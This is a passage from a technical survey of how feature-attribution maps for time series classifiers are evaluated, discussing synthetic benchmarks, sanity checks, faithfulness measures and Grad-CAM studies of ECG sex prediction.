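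*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses eight artificial datasets of 150-step series. Each series contains one pattern at a random place: a plateau, a smooth bump, a wave that repeats every 10 steps, or a straight ramp. Both classes contain the same kind of pattern. In four datasets, the pattern lasts 60 steps in both classes but is twice as high in class 1. In the other four, it is equally high but lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

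The classifiers were ResNet and InceptionTime. Both were at least 90 per cent accurate on every dataset, except that InceptionTime reached only 72 per cent on bumps of different heights. The highlights came from three methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradients on the way from a blank series to the real one) and occlusion (which covers parts of the series and records the change in the classifier's output). Baer and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, but scoring those two methods raises the same problems.

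### Two scores that disagree

The first score measures overlap with the pattern. One goes through the time steps from the brightest to the dimmest. Precision is the share of the steps so far that lie in the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern found so far. A random map has an area under the precision–recall curve roughly equal to the share of the series that the pattern covers, so Baer and colleagues correct for that:

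overlap = (area − share covered) / (1 − share covered)

The overlap is about 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect map. If the pattern covers 40 per cent of the series and the area is 0.7, the overlap is 0.5.

The second score can be computed without knowing the pattern. The test replaces time steps one by one, starting with the brightest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each replacement. It then repeats this on a fresh copy, starting with the dimmest. The degradation score is the average probability in the second run minus the average in the first. If the probability averages 0.9 when the dimmest steps are replaced first and 0.3 when the brightest are, the score is 0.6. Baer and colleagues used both zeros and random noise as replacement values.

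Overlap was higher for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, while degradation was higher for class 0 on six, although a map that highlights the pattern should do well on both scores. Within each dataset and class, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

The results for occlusion on waves of two heights show how this can look:

| Score | ResNet, low wave | ResNet, high wave | InceptionTime, low wave | InceptionTime, high wave |
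|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Degradation, zeros | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Degradation, noise | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The class with the better overlap has the worse degradation score for ResNet, but not for InceptionTime. InceptionTime's result is not limited to waves. In the paper's detailed results, its degradation score, averaged over the methods and fills, favours class 1 on five of the eight datasets. Most of the contradiction therefore comes from ResNet.

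Some of the difference in overlap is probably real, because a high wave stands out from the noise along its whole length, while the noise hides parts of a low one. Baer and colleagues conclude that the methods work better for one class than for the other.

The degradation score has a separate weakness, which may explain the reversal. Both classes contain only series with a pattern, so a series whose pattern has been removed is unlike anything in the training data, yet the network still assigns it to a class. Suppose the network gives such series a 0.9 probability of being class 1. If it originally classified a class-0 series correctly with a probability of 0.95, removing the region highlighted by a perfect map would lower that probability to 0.1. For a class-1 series classified with the same probability, it would fall only to 0.9. The class-0 map would therefore score much better, although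 both maps are perfect. Testing each network on pure noise would show which class it predicts when there is no pattern, but Baer and colleagues do not report that check.

Plateaus scored low on both measures, probably because the methods highlighted the edges, where the level changes, but not the middle. Missing the middle greatly reduces the overlap. For a 60-step plateau, a map that ranks the three steps just inside each edge first and all other steps at random would score about 0.19 by the formula above. The published scores for plateaus of different heights average 0.19 for class 0 and 0.24 for class 1. A network may be able to detect a plateau from an edge alone, so a low score here is weak evidence against the map.

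### Where a map for "no bump" should point

In many practical tasks, a classifier must distinguish series that contain something, such as a fault, from series that lack it. If series in class A have a bump and those in class B are flat, the right region to highlight in A is the bump, but B has no such region.

A faithful map for B can look different depending on how the network solves the task. One network might have a single feature map that detects bumps, with a weight of 1 for A and −1 for B, and a constant that favours B when there is no bump. On a flat series the feature map is 0, 0, 0, 0, so the class activation map for B is blank. The score for B comes entirely from the constant, which is not tied to any position. Another network might detect flatness, with a feature map of 1, 1, 1, 1 on the same series. Its map for B is uniform because every flat stretch contributes equally. Both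 maps are correct, and the two networks could be equally accurate.

Rescaling can make either map misleading. If noise changes the first network's feature map to 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0, the raw map for B is −0.01, 0, −0.02, 0. Min–max scaling converts this to 0.5, 1, 0, 1, so the user sees two bright red spots on a series in which nothing happens.

LIME's coefficients depend on the fill value. With a flat fill, every coefficient is 0, much as with the flattened T wave of an ischaemic beat. If the fill contains a bump, only the intact series counts as B. With four segments and equally weighted copies, each segment then gets a coefficient of 1/8, because the series counts as B under one of the eight masks that keep the segment and none of the eight that remove it.

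Overlap scores don't work for B either. If the correct answer is "nowhere", calculating recall means dividing by zero. If it is "everywhere", any map has perfect precision, and the corrected score is 0/0. A benchmark has to leave such a class out or adopt a convention for it, and an average over both classes depends on that choice.

It seems more useful to test what would turn a B series into an A, by inserting a bump at each position in turn and plotting how far the probability of B falls. If it falls equally everywhere, the network was relying on the whole series. If it falls only around step 40, the network was relying on the absence of a bump there. The plot shows where the network is sensitive to a bump, not which events occur in the recording. Highlighting an empty stretch makes sense when the missing feature has a usual place, as the waves of a heartbeat do.

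Baer and colleagues' datasets with patterns of different lengths contain a milder version of this problem. A 30-step wave differs from a 60-step wave by stopping earlier, so the quiet steps after it are part of the evidence for "short". The overlap score counts only the 30 steps of the wave as correct, so a map that also highlights the quiet steps scores lower. This may be one reason why class 0 scored worse.

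### Frequency, phase and amplitude

In other tasks the evidence is present but spread over the whole series. In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) ran ten experiments on artificial series built from sine waves. In four, the class depended on whether a short shape was present. In the other six, it depended on the waves' frequency, phase (how far a wave is shifted sideways) or amplitude, with two experiments for each.

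*What about the Latent Space?* tested LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLift (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input). When a property of the whole wave decided the class, the methods systematically failed to produce relevant highlights. A poor classifier can't be the general explanation, because the paper's accuracy table shows that the plain convolutional network was right for 96 per cent of the frequency and phase series and for nearly all of the amplitude series. It was right for only 62 per cent of the series with short shapes, although highlights are supposed to suit that task.

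A single wave shows why the maps are hard to read. Its value at time t is A sin(2πft + φ), where A is the amplitude, f the frequency and φ the phase. A small change in each quantity alters the curve in different places:

| Quantity changed | Change in the value at time t | Where the change is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | sin(2πft + φ) × ΔA | Peaks and troughs |
| Phase | A cos(2πft + φ) × Δφ | Where the curve crosses its midline |
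| Frequency | 2πt A cos(2πft + φ) × Δf | Midline crossings, more so towards the end |

A map that marked these differences perfectly would show a row of stripes. For a difference in frequency, the stripes would get brighter towards the end only because the formula fixes the phase at the start, not because anything special happens at the end of the recording.

LIME cannot distinguish segments that are each sufficient from segments that are all needed, as in the two-segment heartbeat. If any quarter of the series is enough to recognise the frequency and the copies are weighted equally, each quarter gets a coefficient of 1 − 7/8 = 1/8, the same as in the flat series filled with bumps. With ten segments, both coefficients drop to about 0.002, and sampling noise determines which segment looks brightest.

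On a recording of engine noise such as FordA's, a bright patch is poor evidence that a fault occurred at that moment. Schröder and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a highlight on one specific segment points to a distinctive shape, and that another method is needed when the map is uninterpretable. This rule can mislead because rescaling can turn a nearly uniform map into one with a compact patch. Cutting the recording to start slightly later would be a useful check, since a highlight on a real event moves with the event, while an accidental one may stay in place or disappear.

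As an alternative, they recommend counterfactual methods, which show the series beside a similar one from the other class. In their examples, this comparison showed a difference in peak height or a sideways shift. They suggest that a user who already knows that frequency matters compute the frequencies first, then apply both the classifier and the highlighting to those.

Like Rezaei and Liu's method, two others score frequencies without changing the classifier. *Explaining time series models using frequency masking* (2024) removes frequencies instead of time steps and measures the effect on the output. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) splits the series with a bank of filters, each letting through one range of frequencies, and learns which combination of ranges best explains the prediction. Either method could identify the decisive band in an engine recording, but they can't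 fully replace a map over time. If two classes differ only in phase, both contain the same frequencies with the same strength, so a highlighted band would not show what differs. A single knock is also easier to locate on a map over time, because it has an obvious place in time but is spread over many frequencies.

### Larger benchmarks

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) presented the first large benchmark of this kind. (This Ismail is not the Ismail Fawaz of the 2018 review or the Ismail-Fawaz of the rehabilitation study.) The researchers built 70 datasets of series with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They added a constant to the values in a known block of channels and steps for one class and subtracted it for the other. Because they knew how they had generated the noise, they could replace highlighted values with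 fresh draws from the same process instead of artificial-looking values.

None of the gradient-based and occlusion-based methods they tried was reliable. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps, including channels that contained only noise. The type of network mattered more than the choice of method. Like Baer and colleagues later, they found that a drop in performance is a poor guide to correctness. In most cases, the methods whose highlights caused the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall.

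Their remedy separates time from channels. It first masks each time step and measures how much the whole map changes. At the steps where the map changes a lot, it then masks one channel at a time and multiplies the two results. This improved the maps substantially.

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer objected that six of the seven kinds of data were really images with one axis relabelled as time. The published version generates the background with seven processes, several of which behave like time series, but most of the planted signals are still blocks with a constant offset.

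Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, also criticise such offsets, because a network can detect them without learning anything about order in time. Their own series have six channels of 500 steps. Two channels each contain a 100-step wave, and the label depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold, so the network has to find both waves and combine them.

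Turbé and colleagues scored the highlights by replacing the brightest time steps with noise and measuring the drop in the network's output. They trained the networks on series with up to 80 per cent of the steps already replaced by noise, so that the altered series would not be unfamiliar. This makes the drop easier to interpret, although a network may still be biased towards one class when little of the signal is left. For the convolutional network, the best method, Shapley value sampling, scored 0.757. KernelShap, the method most like LIME, scored 0.335, barely above the 0.312 of a random map. They also found that the relevance values work only as a ranking. A step with a relevance of 0.1 mattered more than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction.

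Neither benchmark includes Grad-CAM or LIME. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Turbé and colleagues' series, here called FreqSum, and on three other artificial datasets. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, not corrected for chance.

| Dataset | Random map | LIME | LIMESegment | Grad-CAM | TimeSliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | 0.35 | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 0.94 |
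| SeqComb, one channel | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| SeqComb, several channels | 0.22 | 0.23 | – | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| LowVar | 0.08 | 0.10 | – | 0.55 | 0.99 |

With Baer and colleagues' correction, Grad-CAM scores about halfway between a random map and a perfect one on all four datasets, while LIME scores at most 4 per cent of the way from random to perfect.

LIME's result probably reflects how Pandey and colleagues used it more than how LIME performs in general. They criticize existing methods for treating time points independently, which suggests that they switched single steps on and off. Almost every perturbed copy of a series would then have gaps throughout the decisive pattern, and no single step would matter much. They could run LIMESegment, which switches whole segments, on only one of the four artificial datasets. It scored 0.76 there and beat Grad-CAM, but it did worse than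 Grad-CAM in a different test on the real FordA recordings.

Grad-CAM's score is also somewhat flattering, because the test measures only whether a map shows *when* the decisive pattern occurred, so merging the channels doesn't lower the score. On FreqSum, a map could score perfectly without showing which two of the six channels contain the waves. TimeSliver, which has the highest scores, is Pandey and colleagues' own design. It is a different classifier with built-in highlights, so it can't explain an existing network.

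Until recently, each group had to write its own generator for such series. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) offers a software package that plants the patterns, records where they are and computes several scores. The choice of score still matters. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total colour that falls inside the pattern. A map that puts 80 per cent of its colour just inside the edges of a plateau therefore scores at least 0.8, although it would do badly on overlap.

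### When the network ignores the planted pattern

All the overlap scores are based on the assumption that the network uses the whole planted pattern and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues point out that a network may need only part of the pattern, or may find useful information elsewhere.

Baer and colleagues' own series seem to contain such information. Before training, they scaled the series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the noise originally has a standard deviation of 1 and a plateau of height A covers 40 per cent of the series, the standard deviation of the whole is

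√(1 + A² × 0.4 × 0.6)

The standard deviation of the whole series is 1.11 when the plateau has height 1 and 1.4 when it has height 2. Scaling each series separately divides its values by this standard deviation, so the noise outside the plateau ends up with a standard deviation of 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. A network could often tell the classes apart from the background alone, because the background varies less when the plateau is higher.

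A faithful map of a network that uses the background would highlight the background and score below zero for overlap. Occlusion scored −0.03 and −0.07 for ResNet on these plateaus. It may have produced bad maps, or it may have correctly shown that the network used the background. The overlap score can't distinguish the two.

The researchers could test whether the network relies on the plateau or the background, because they know the noise and the pattern separately. They could halve the height of the plateau in a class-1 series, leave the noise unchanged, and run the network on the result twice, first scaled with the original series' mean and standard deviation, then with the altered series' own. If the label changes even with the original scaling, the network responds to the plateau itself, and a map that leaves the plateau and its edges dark is wrong. If the label changes only with the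 new scaling, the network probably relies on the background, and the same map may be right. This test is impossible with a real recording, because nobody knows what the signal would have been without the pattern.

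## Nine highlighting methods put through six tests

Real recordings have no planted decisive pattern to check a highlight map against, so people have to judge the map by how it behaves. The map should, for example, change when the network changes and stay much the same when the series barely changes. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) put nine highlighting methods through six tests of this kind. Their 729 experiments covered motion-sensor recordings of an electric screwdriver and six UCR datasets, including FordA and FordB.

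Five of the nine methods are familiar from earlier cases: Grad-CAM, LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients. The other four are:

- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the series;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer, working back to the input;
- guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network;
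- Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map to add detail.

| Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the network's weights | Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP | Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, LRP |
| Alter highlighted points | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| Compare maps for two classes | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
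| Add a little noise to the series | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, LRP, Kernel SHAP | Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME |
| Compare series of the same class | Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients | SmoothGrad, LIME, Kernel SHAP |
| Compare the map with labelled stretches | Grad-CAM | Most others |

No method did well on all six tests, and the six scores hardly correlated with one another. The scores depended much more on the dataset than on the choice between two convolutional networks, so this ranking may not hold for another user's data.

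### Randomising the weights

If a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, produces a highlight map that looks like the trained network's, then the trained network's map probably doesn't show what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test on photographs, along with a variant that compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels. The paper also points out that an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some highlight maps. The equivalent for a plotted series would be a program that colours every steep stretch. On GunPoint it would mark the raising and lowering of the arm, much as the published class activation maps do.

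Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights, while those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Looking at a map was a poor way to tell whether it had changed. The integrated-gradients map of a bird still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although its signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones.

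Löffler and colleagues randomised one layer after another, from output to input, and averaged the similarity between the original map and each new one. LIME's maps changed a lot, but Guided Grad-CAM's often did not.

LIME's success here is weak evidence, because a map of pure noise also passes. The similarity index in this test, SSIM, depends on how far two maps rise and fall together. Two unrelated maps score close to 0, which counts as the best result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uncorrelated noise minimises the expected index under mild conditions. LIME draws random masks, so its map would change somewhat even if the network stayed the same. Comparing the change in this test with the difference between two LIME runs on the intact network is necessary to find out how much of it comes from the network.

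Failing the randomisation test doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful either. Randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact, and if those don't respond to part of the input, no later layer can use it. A faithful map should therefore leave that part dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also covered highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and LRP, which do badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients on this one.

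Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass, but by SSIM its maps hardly changed, like those of the two guided methods. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may make any two of them score as similar on SSIM.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome also depends on the task. An untrained network may highlight a single digit on a blank background because there is nothing else to highlight, and the trained network's map will look the same even though it is right. They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The untrained network's map covered both photographs and the trained network's covered only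 the espresso, so guided backpropagation now passed.

They accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but argue that a careful version of the test is so easy that it can't separate good methods from bad ones. A single bump on a flat line resembles the digit on its blank background. A user could join two recordings end to end, train the network to classify only the first, and check whether the map leaves the second unhighlighted.

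### Single points or a whole stretch

Löffler and colleagues measured in two ways whether altering the highlighted parts lowers the probability of the predicted class. The first replaces the most strongly highlighted time steps one by one, up to a fifth of the series, with the dataset's average at that time step, and averages the class probability over these replacements. The second overwrites the whole stretch around the most strongly highlighted step.

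Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did best when the researchers altered single points but scored comparatively low when they altered a stretch. They explain that overwriting one stretch is a fair test only if the evidence lies in one place. If a vibration runs through the whole recording, or if a second stretch is enough for the label, the label's probability hardly falls even though the map is correct. Scores for stretches were indeed very low on FordA, the engine recordings. The researchers recommend altering single points when in doubt.

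Altering single points is also a problem because it can add features the original series lacked. Suppose a series climbs through 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the dataset's average is 0. Replacing the third value gives 1, 2, 0, 4, 5, 6, which still climbs but now has a sharp dip. Only replacing all six values removes the climb. So when few points have been replaced, the procedure partly measures how the network reacts to dips. In FordB's engine noise, scattered replacements add high frequencies wherever they fall, which may be why even a random map scored 0.57. The researchers take that score as a warning about the other methods' scores.

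The two procedures also use different amounts of the map. Overwriting a stretch uses only the position of the brightest step, so two maps that share it get the same score even if they differ everywhere else. Replacing single points uses the order of the brightest fifth of the steps. In a smooth Grad-CAM map, those steps are mostly neighbours, so replacing them eventually removes one or more whole stretches. Löffler and colleagues take the higher scores for single points as a sign that the methods can pinpoint individual features. This doesn't follow for Grad-CAM, because each value in the last feature maps of their FCN covers 15 time steps.

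That FCN also keeps the highest value of each feature map, where the standard one takes the mean. If a feature map is 3, 0, 2.9, 0, the class score uses only the 3, but Grad-CAM colours the third position almost as brightly as the first. The Grad-CAM map is therefore no longer an exact breakdown of the score. It may still do well in tests that alter the series, because the network uses the 2.9 once the 3 is gone.

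Training choices also shifted the results. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved the scores for single points, while penalties on large weights tended to improve those for stretches. A plausible reason is that dropout makes a network rely on many features, whereas the penalties can make it rely on only a few. The networks' accuracies on FordA were within about 1 per cent of each other, so a method's score can depend on how the network was trained even when accuracy barely changes. A good score may not even mean that the highlight is in the right place, since Baer and colleagues found that such scores disagreed with the known positions of planted patterns.

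### Why this class and not another?

Löffler and colleagues tested whether a map depends on the class by computing one map for the most likely class and one for the least likely, then measuring their cosine similarity. It is 1 for maps with the same pattern, 0 for maps with nothing in common and −1 for opposites. Grad-CAM's maps differed most between the two classes, while integrated gradients and guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both.

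With only two classes, some of the difference between their maps is automatic, as it was for the "up" and "down" maps of share prices. If LIME uses the same masks for both classes, its coefficients for one are the negatives of those for the other. Grad-CAM removes negative values, so the similarity between its maps can't fall below 0, but a blank map for the unlikely class would also count as having nothing in common with the other map. The test can expose a method that ignores the class, but a good score doesn't show that either map is correct.

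The least likely class is also the easiest comparison. A user usually wants to know what separates the predicted class from the runner-up. Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, designed a method called DEMUX for this. It learns a map for every class at the same time:

1. For each class it picks two real series as sources of replacement values, one from the group most like the series in question and one from the group least like it.
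2. It replaces time steps according to the current maps and runs the classifier on the result.
3. It adjusts the maps so that the steps it keeps preserve the original class probabilities. It also favours maps with few highlights and similar scores for neighbouring steps.
4. It lowers the predicted class's scores at steps that matter for other classes too.

The final map is an average of at least ten good maps from late in this process, which reduces the variation between runs.

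On five UCR datasets with a feed-forward network as the classifier, 30 to 38 per cent of the time steps LIME highlighted for the predicted class were also highlighted for other classes. For DEMUX the overlap was between 0.2 and 4.3 per cent, but DEMUX is designed to reduce this overlap, so the result mainly confirms that its optimisation works. A small overlap also doesn't show that the highlighted steps matter to the classifier. Dynamask, a rival method, had an overlap of 0.27 per cent on Meat, a dataset of infrared spectra, but its highlights hardly affected the classifier's output. In a test that adds and removes time steps in order of brightness, where 1 is the best score, Dynamask scored 0.05, LIME 0.15 and DEMUX 0.58. On another dataset, Trace, with a recurrent network as the classifier, LIME scored 0.86 and DEMUX only 0.25.

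Doddaiah and colleagues show one spectrum from the Meat dataset to which the classifier gave probabilities of 88 per cent for chicken, 11 for pork and 1 for turkey. DEMUX marked three stretches as specific to chicken, while the other methods coloured many of the same regions for both chicken and turkey. But the figure leaves out pork, the only serious alternative to chicken. For a network that averages its feature maps just before the output layer, subtracting the raw pork map from the raw chicken map would show exactly which regions favour chicken over pork, without the 5,000 rounds of optimisation that DEMUX needs. DEMUX is better for networks without this averaging step.

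### Small noise and similar series

If a small amount of noise doesn't change the prediction, it shouldn't change the map much either. Löffler and colleagues added random noise many times and recorded the largest change in the map. Grad-CAM was relatively robust, but LIME was not. The test is slow, and on one combination of network and dataset it reached a 12-day time limit.

LIME's maps vary between runs, and the settings used here made them vary more. The researchers used 1,000 copies and about 50 segments, so each segment of a 150-step series covered about three steps. If the classifier's outputs differ from the surrogate's by about 0.2, each coefficient is typically off by about 0.013, while a probability difference of 1 spread evenly over 50 segments gives each a coefficient of only 0.02. The weighting also counted nearly every copy equally, so the coefficients describe the classifier's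 behavior on heavily altered series as much as on the original. LIME might do considerably better with five or ten segments.

The fifth test compares the maps of different series in the same class, using dynamic time warping to allow for differences in when events occur. LIME's maps differed a lot, while Guided Grad-CAM's were highly stable on every dataset. But Guided Grad-CAM's map often stays the same when the network's weights are random, so its stability may come from the similar shapes of the series rather than from anything the network learned. Löffler and colleagues therefore advise looking at stability only after establishing that a map is faithful. Unstable maps are not always wrong, since engine recordings such as FordA's need not contain a common event at a common point, and correct maps of them may well differ.

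### One stretch in two windows

Monitoring software often cuts a long recording into overlapping windows and classifies each one, so the same stretch can get two saliency maps. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) simulated this in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* by placing a series at the start, middle or end of a longer window and filling the remaining time and three extra channels with noise. They used integrated gradients and two methods that replace or shuffle values to check whether the series' own values kept the same order of importance.

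They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across five datasets, the average tau ranged from −0.11 to 0.32 for a transformer, from −0.03 to 0.48 for a convolutional network, and from 0.48 to 0.95 for a recurrent network (LSTM).

The LSTM's maps were consistent largely because they kept highlighting the last time steps, whatever those contained. On a dataset of power demand, one method reached a tau of 0.94 for the LSTM, but almost none of its highest-scoring values lay inside the real series. A map can therefore be consistent across windows and still highlight noise. An inconsistent map isn't necessarily wrong either, because a network may use the same stretch differently depending on what surrounds it. In this test, each stretch was surrounded by noise instead of the neighbouring part of a real recording.

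In a second experiment, Balestra and colleagues swapped the real channel with one of the noise channels and found that the highlights often did not move with the real channel. But they trained a new network for the swapped data, so some of the difference may come from the network rather than the highlighting method.

They did not test Grad-CAM, but we can work out how it should behave on a network that averages its feature maps. Each value in the raw map depends only on its receptive field and on fixed weights. Two overlapping windows of equal length should therefore give the same raw values where they overlap, except near the edges, as long as the windows are not normalised separately. In the standard FCN, the affected edge is about seven steps wide. The colours can still differ if each map is scaled to its own maximum. For example, if the shared stretch has raw values of 1, 2 and 3 and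 one window also contains a 6, the 3 appears at half brightness in that window and at full brightness in the other. Comparing windows therefore requires a common colour scale.

### Highlights inside the labelled stretch

People had labelled the stretch belonging to each activity in the screwdriver recordings, and the U-Time network assigns a class to every time step. Löffler and colleagues kept only the predictions at steps whose highlight was above a set fraction of the map's maximum, then calculated how much of each labelled stretch these covered. Grad-CAM's coverage was nearly perfect, but the other methods' highlights matched the labels only slightly.

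This score favours broad maps. A uniformly bright map keeps every prediction, so it gets the best score the network's accuracy allows. If the network recognises a ten-step activity by its first and last steps, a faithful map highlights only those two steps, or 20 per cent of the activity. Grad-CAM's lead may therefore reflect its smoothness as much as its accuracy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the general objection that such comparisons mix plausibility with faithfulness.

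The score can also help check the labels. The highlights lay more towards the middle of the labelled stretches than at their ends, which the researchers take as a sign that people had drawn the labels too long. No highlighting method worked on the recurrent network they tried for the same task, which has no convolutional layers for Grad-CAM to use. That network was slightly more accurate than U-Time (85 against 83 per cent).

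### Several meanings of "faithful"

Sarpong and Commey note that researchers measure faithfulness in several inequivalent ways, which explains some of the disagreement between tests. These measures can differ widely, as in the case of the heartbeat with two abnormal segments, either of which is enough for the label "ischaemic". SHAP gives each segment a score of 0.5.

| Measure of faithfulness | Result for this map | Verdict |
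|---|---|---|
| Do the scores add up to the total change in the output? | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Perfect |
| Does the output survive if only one highlighted segment remains? | It stays at 1 | Perfect |
| Does the output fall if one highlighted segment goes? | It stays at 1 | As bad as possible |
| Does a segment's score predict the effect of removing it? | Predicted fall 0.5, actual fall 0 | Wrong |

All four results correctly describe the same map. A doctor who wonders whether a normal QRS complex would have changed the label needs the third or fourth measure, and a high score on the first would mislead them.

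Another measure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highlighted parts from all the data, trains a new network and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random deletions. Because the new network was trained on data with these gaps, a drop in accuracy is not just due to unfamiliar input. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible measures, though it takes a lot of computation. As with training on fewer electrocardiogram leads, ROAR tests a new network, and the original may have relied on something else.

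### Checks on one's own network

Löffler and colleagues recommend starting with randomised weights and altered points, continuing with class differences and noise, and leaving stability and labelled stretches until last. For one network on FordB, this procedure left plain gradients and LIME, both of which had low robustness on average across the datasets. A published ranking is clearly no substitute for testing the network at hand. Five checks need no labelled stretches and, apart from the random weights in the second, no change to the network:

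1. Run the method twice on the same series. Grad-CAM should give the same map both times. For LIME, the difference between the two maps is the baseline for every later comparison.
2. Replace all the weights with random values and compute the maps again for several series. If the new maps resemble the old ones as closely as two ordinary runs resemble each other, the method is probably showing the shape of the series. A task with a single event on a flat background is an exception.
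3. Replace the highlighted stretch with plausible values and record the change in the label's probability. Do the same for randomly chosen stretches of equal length. If the highlighted stretch has no larger effect, try replacing it together with the next brightest one, in case either is enough.
4. Compute a raw map for the runner-up class as well, and look for the stretches where the two maps differ.
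5. Start the window a few steps later and check that the highlight moves with the event.

Anyone who shares the map should state which class score it explains, what replaced the altered values and how the software scaled the colours. Sarpong and Commey include all three in a ten-item checklist for published highlights, plus the random seeds and the result of at least one randomisation test.

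## Doctors and other users reading heat maps on electrocardiograms

A highlight map can pass checks like these and still be useless to the person looking at it. Two studies used Grad-CAM maps to examine networks that identify a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram. Cardiologists can hardly do this themselves, so they don't know which regions a map should highlight. The first study traced the network's answer to a specific part of the heartbeat. In the second, two physicians found no consistent pattern in the maps and trusted the network less after seeing them.

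### The falling side of the R wave

The QRS complex usually consists of a small dip (Q), a tall spike (R) and a second dip (S). In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021), Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict a person's sex from an electrocardiogram. They used recordings from 8,939 people in one Danish municipality for training and 6,667 in another for testing, and condensed each ten-second recording into one averaged beat of 1.2 seconds, or 600 time steps. The network was right for 89 per cent of the test group, compared with 51 per cent for always answering "woman".

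The researchers computed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and averaged the scores over the leads, so their maps, unlike the highlights on printed pages, mark moments in the beat but not individual leads. In the eight beats they show, the colour falls mainly on the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave.

They also tested the method on networks that measure parts of the heartbeat, where they knew which parts the maps should mark. The map for QRS duration marked the QRS complex, the map for the QT interval marked its two ends, and the maps for wave heights marked the peaks of the waves. Few published maps have this kind of support. The results weren't perfect, though. The PR interval ends where the QRS complex begins, but its map also marked the T wave.

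Even a mark as narrow as the downslope may not show which part of the beat the network used. Sixteen of the network's layers have filters 50 values long, so each value in the last feature maps can depend on at least 785 time steps (1 + 16 × 49), more than the whole beat. The colour on the downslope could therefore reflect the width of the QRS complex or even the T wave. Hicks and colleagues followed up with two experiments that don't rely on the location of the colour.

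In one test, researchers replaced one wave at a time with a straight line. Accuracy fell from 88.8 per cent to 87.5 without the P wave, 79.8 without the T wave and 62.4 without the QRS complex. The network clearly depends on the QRS complex, but the T wave matters too. Because the test blanks the whole complex, it can't show whether the network relies on one particular side of the R wave. As with other masks, part of the drop may also come from the masking generally pushing predictions towards one class.

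In the other, Hicks and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of measurements. QRS duration alone gave 69 per cent accuracy, and adding the heights and timing of the R and S waves raised it to 73 per cent. They conclude that the downslope is a crucial feature, though probably not the only one, and that maps can help people discover medical knowledge.

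The gain of 4 points is a fifth of the 20 that separate QRS duration from the full network, and it may not come from the slope. A slope is a difference in height divided by a difference in time, which a weighted sum of heights and times can't reproduce exactly, so the heights alone might account for the gain. A more direct test would stretch the downslope by a few milliseconds and shorten the rise of the R wave by the same amount, leaving the wave heights and the QRS duration unchanged. If the output hardly changed, the network would be relying on something else in the complex.

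### Ten seconds and two physicians

Six of the same researchers took part in a second study, *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) took a network that had learned to distinguish real electrocardiograms from artificial ones and retrained it on 5,000 recordings to predict the patient's sex, giving it the full ten seconds of eight leads. It was 74 per cent accurate on 2,203 test recordings, with higher accuracy on normal recordings (80 per cent) than on those showing a heart attack (71 per cent).

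Two practising physicians with experience in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology then examined maps with the traces drawn over them. For the closest inspection, the researchers picked 15 maps of normal recordings for which the network was most certain, and did not reveal the patients' sex. Each physician wrote down an impression before the group discussed the results and agreed on a verdict.

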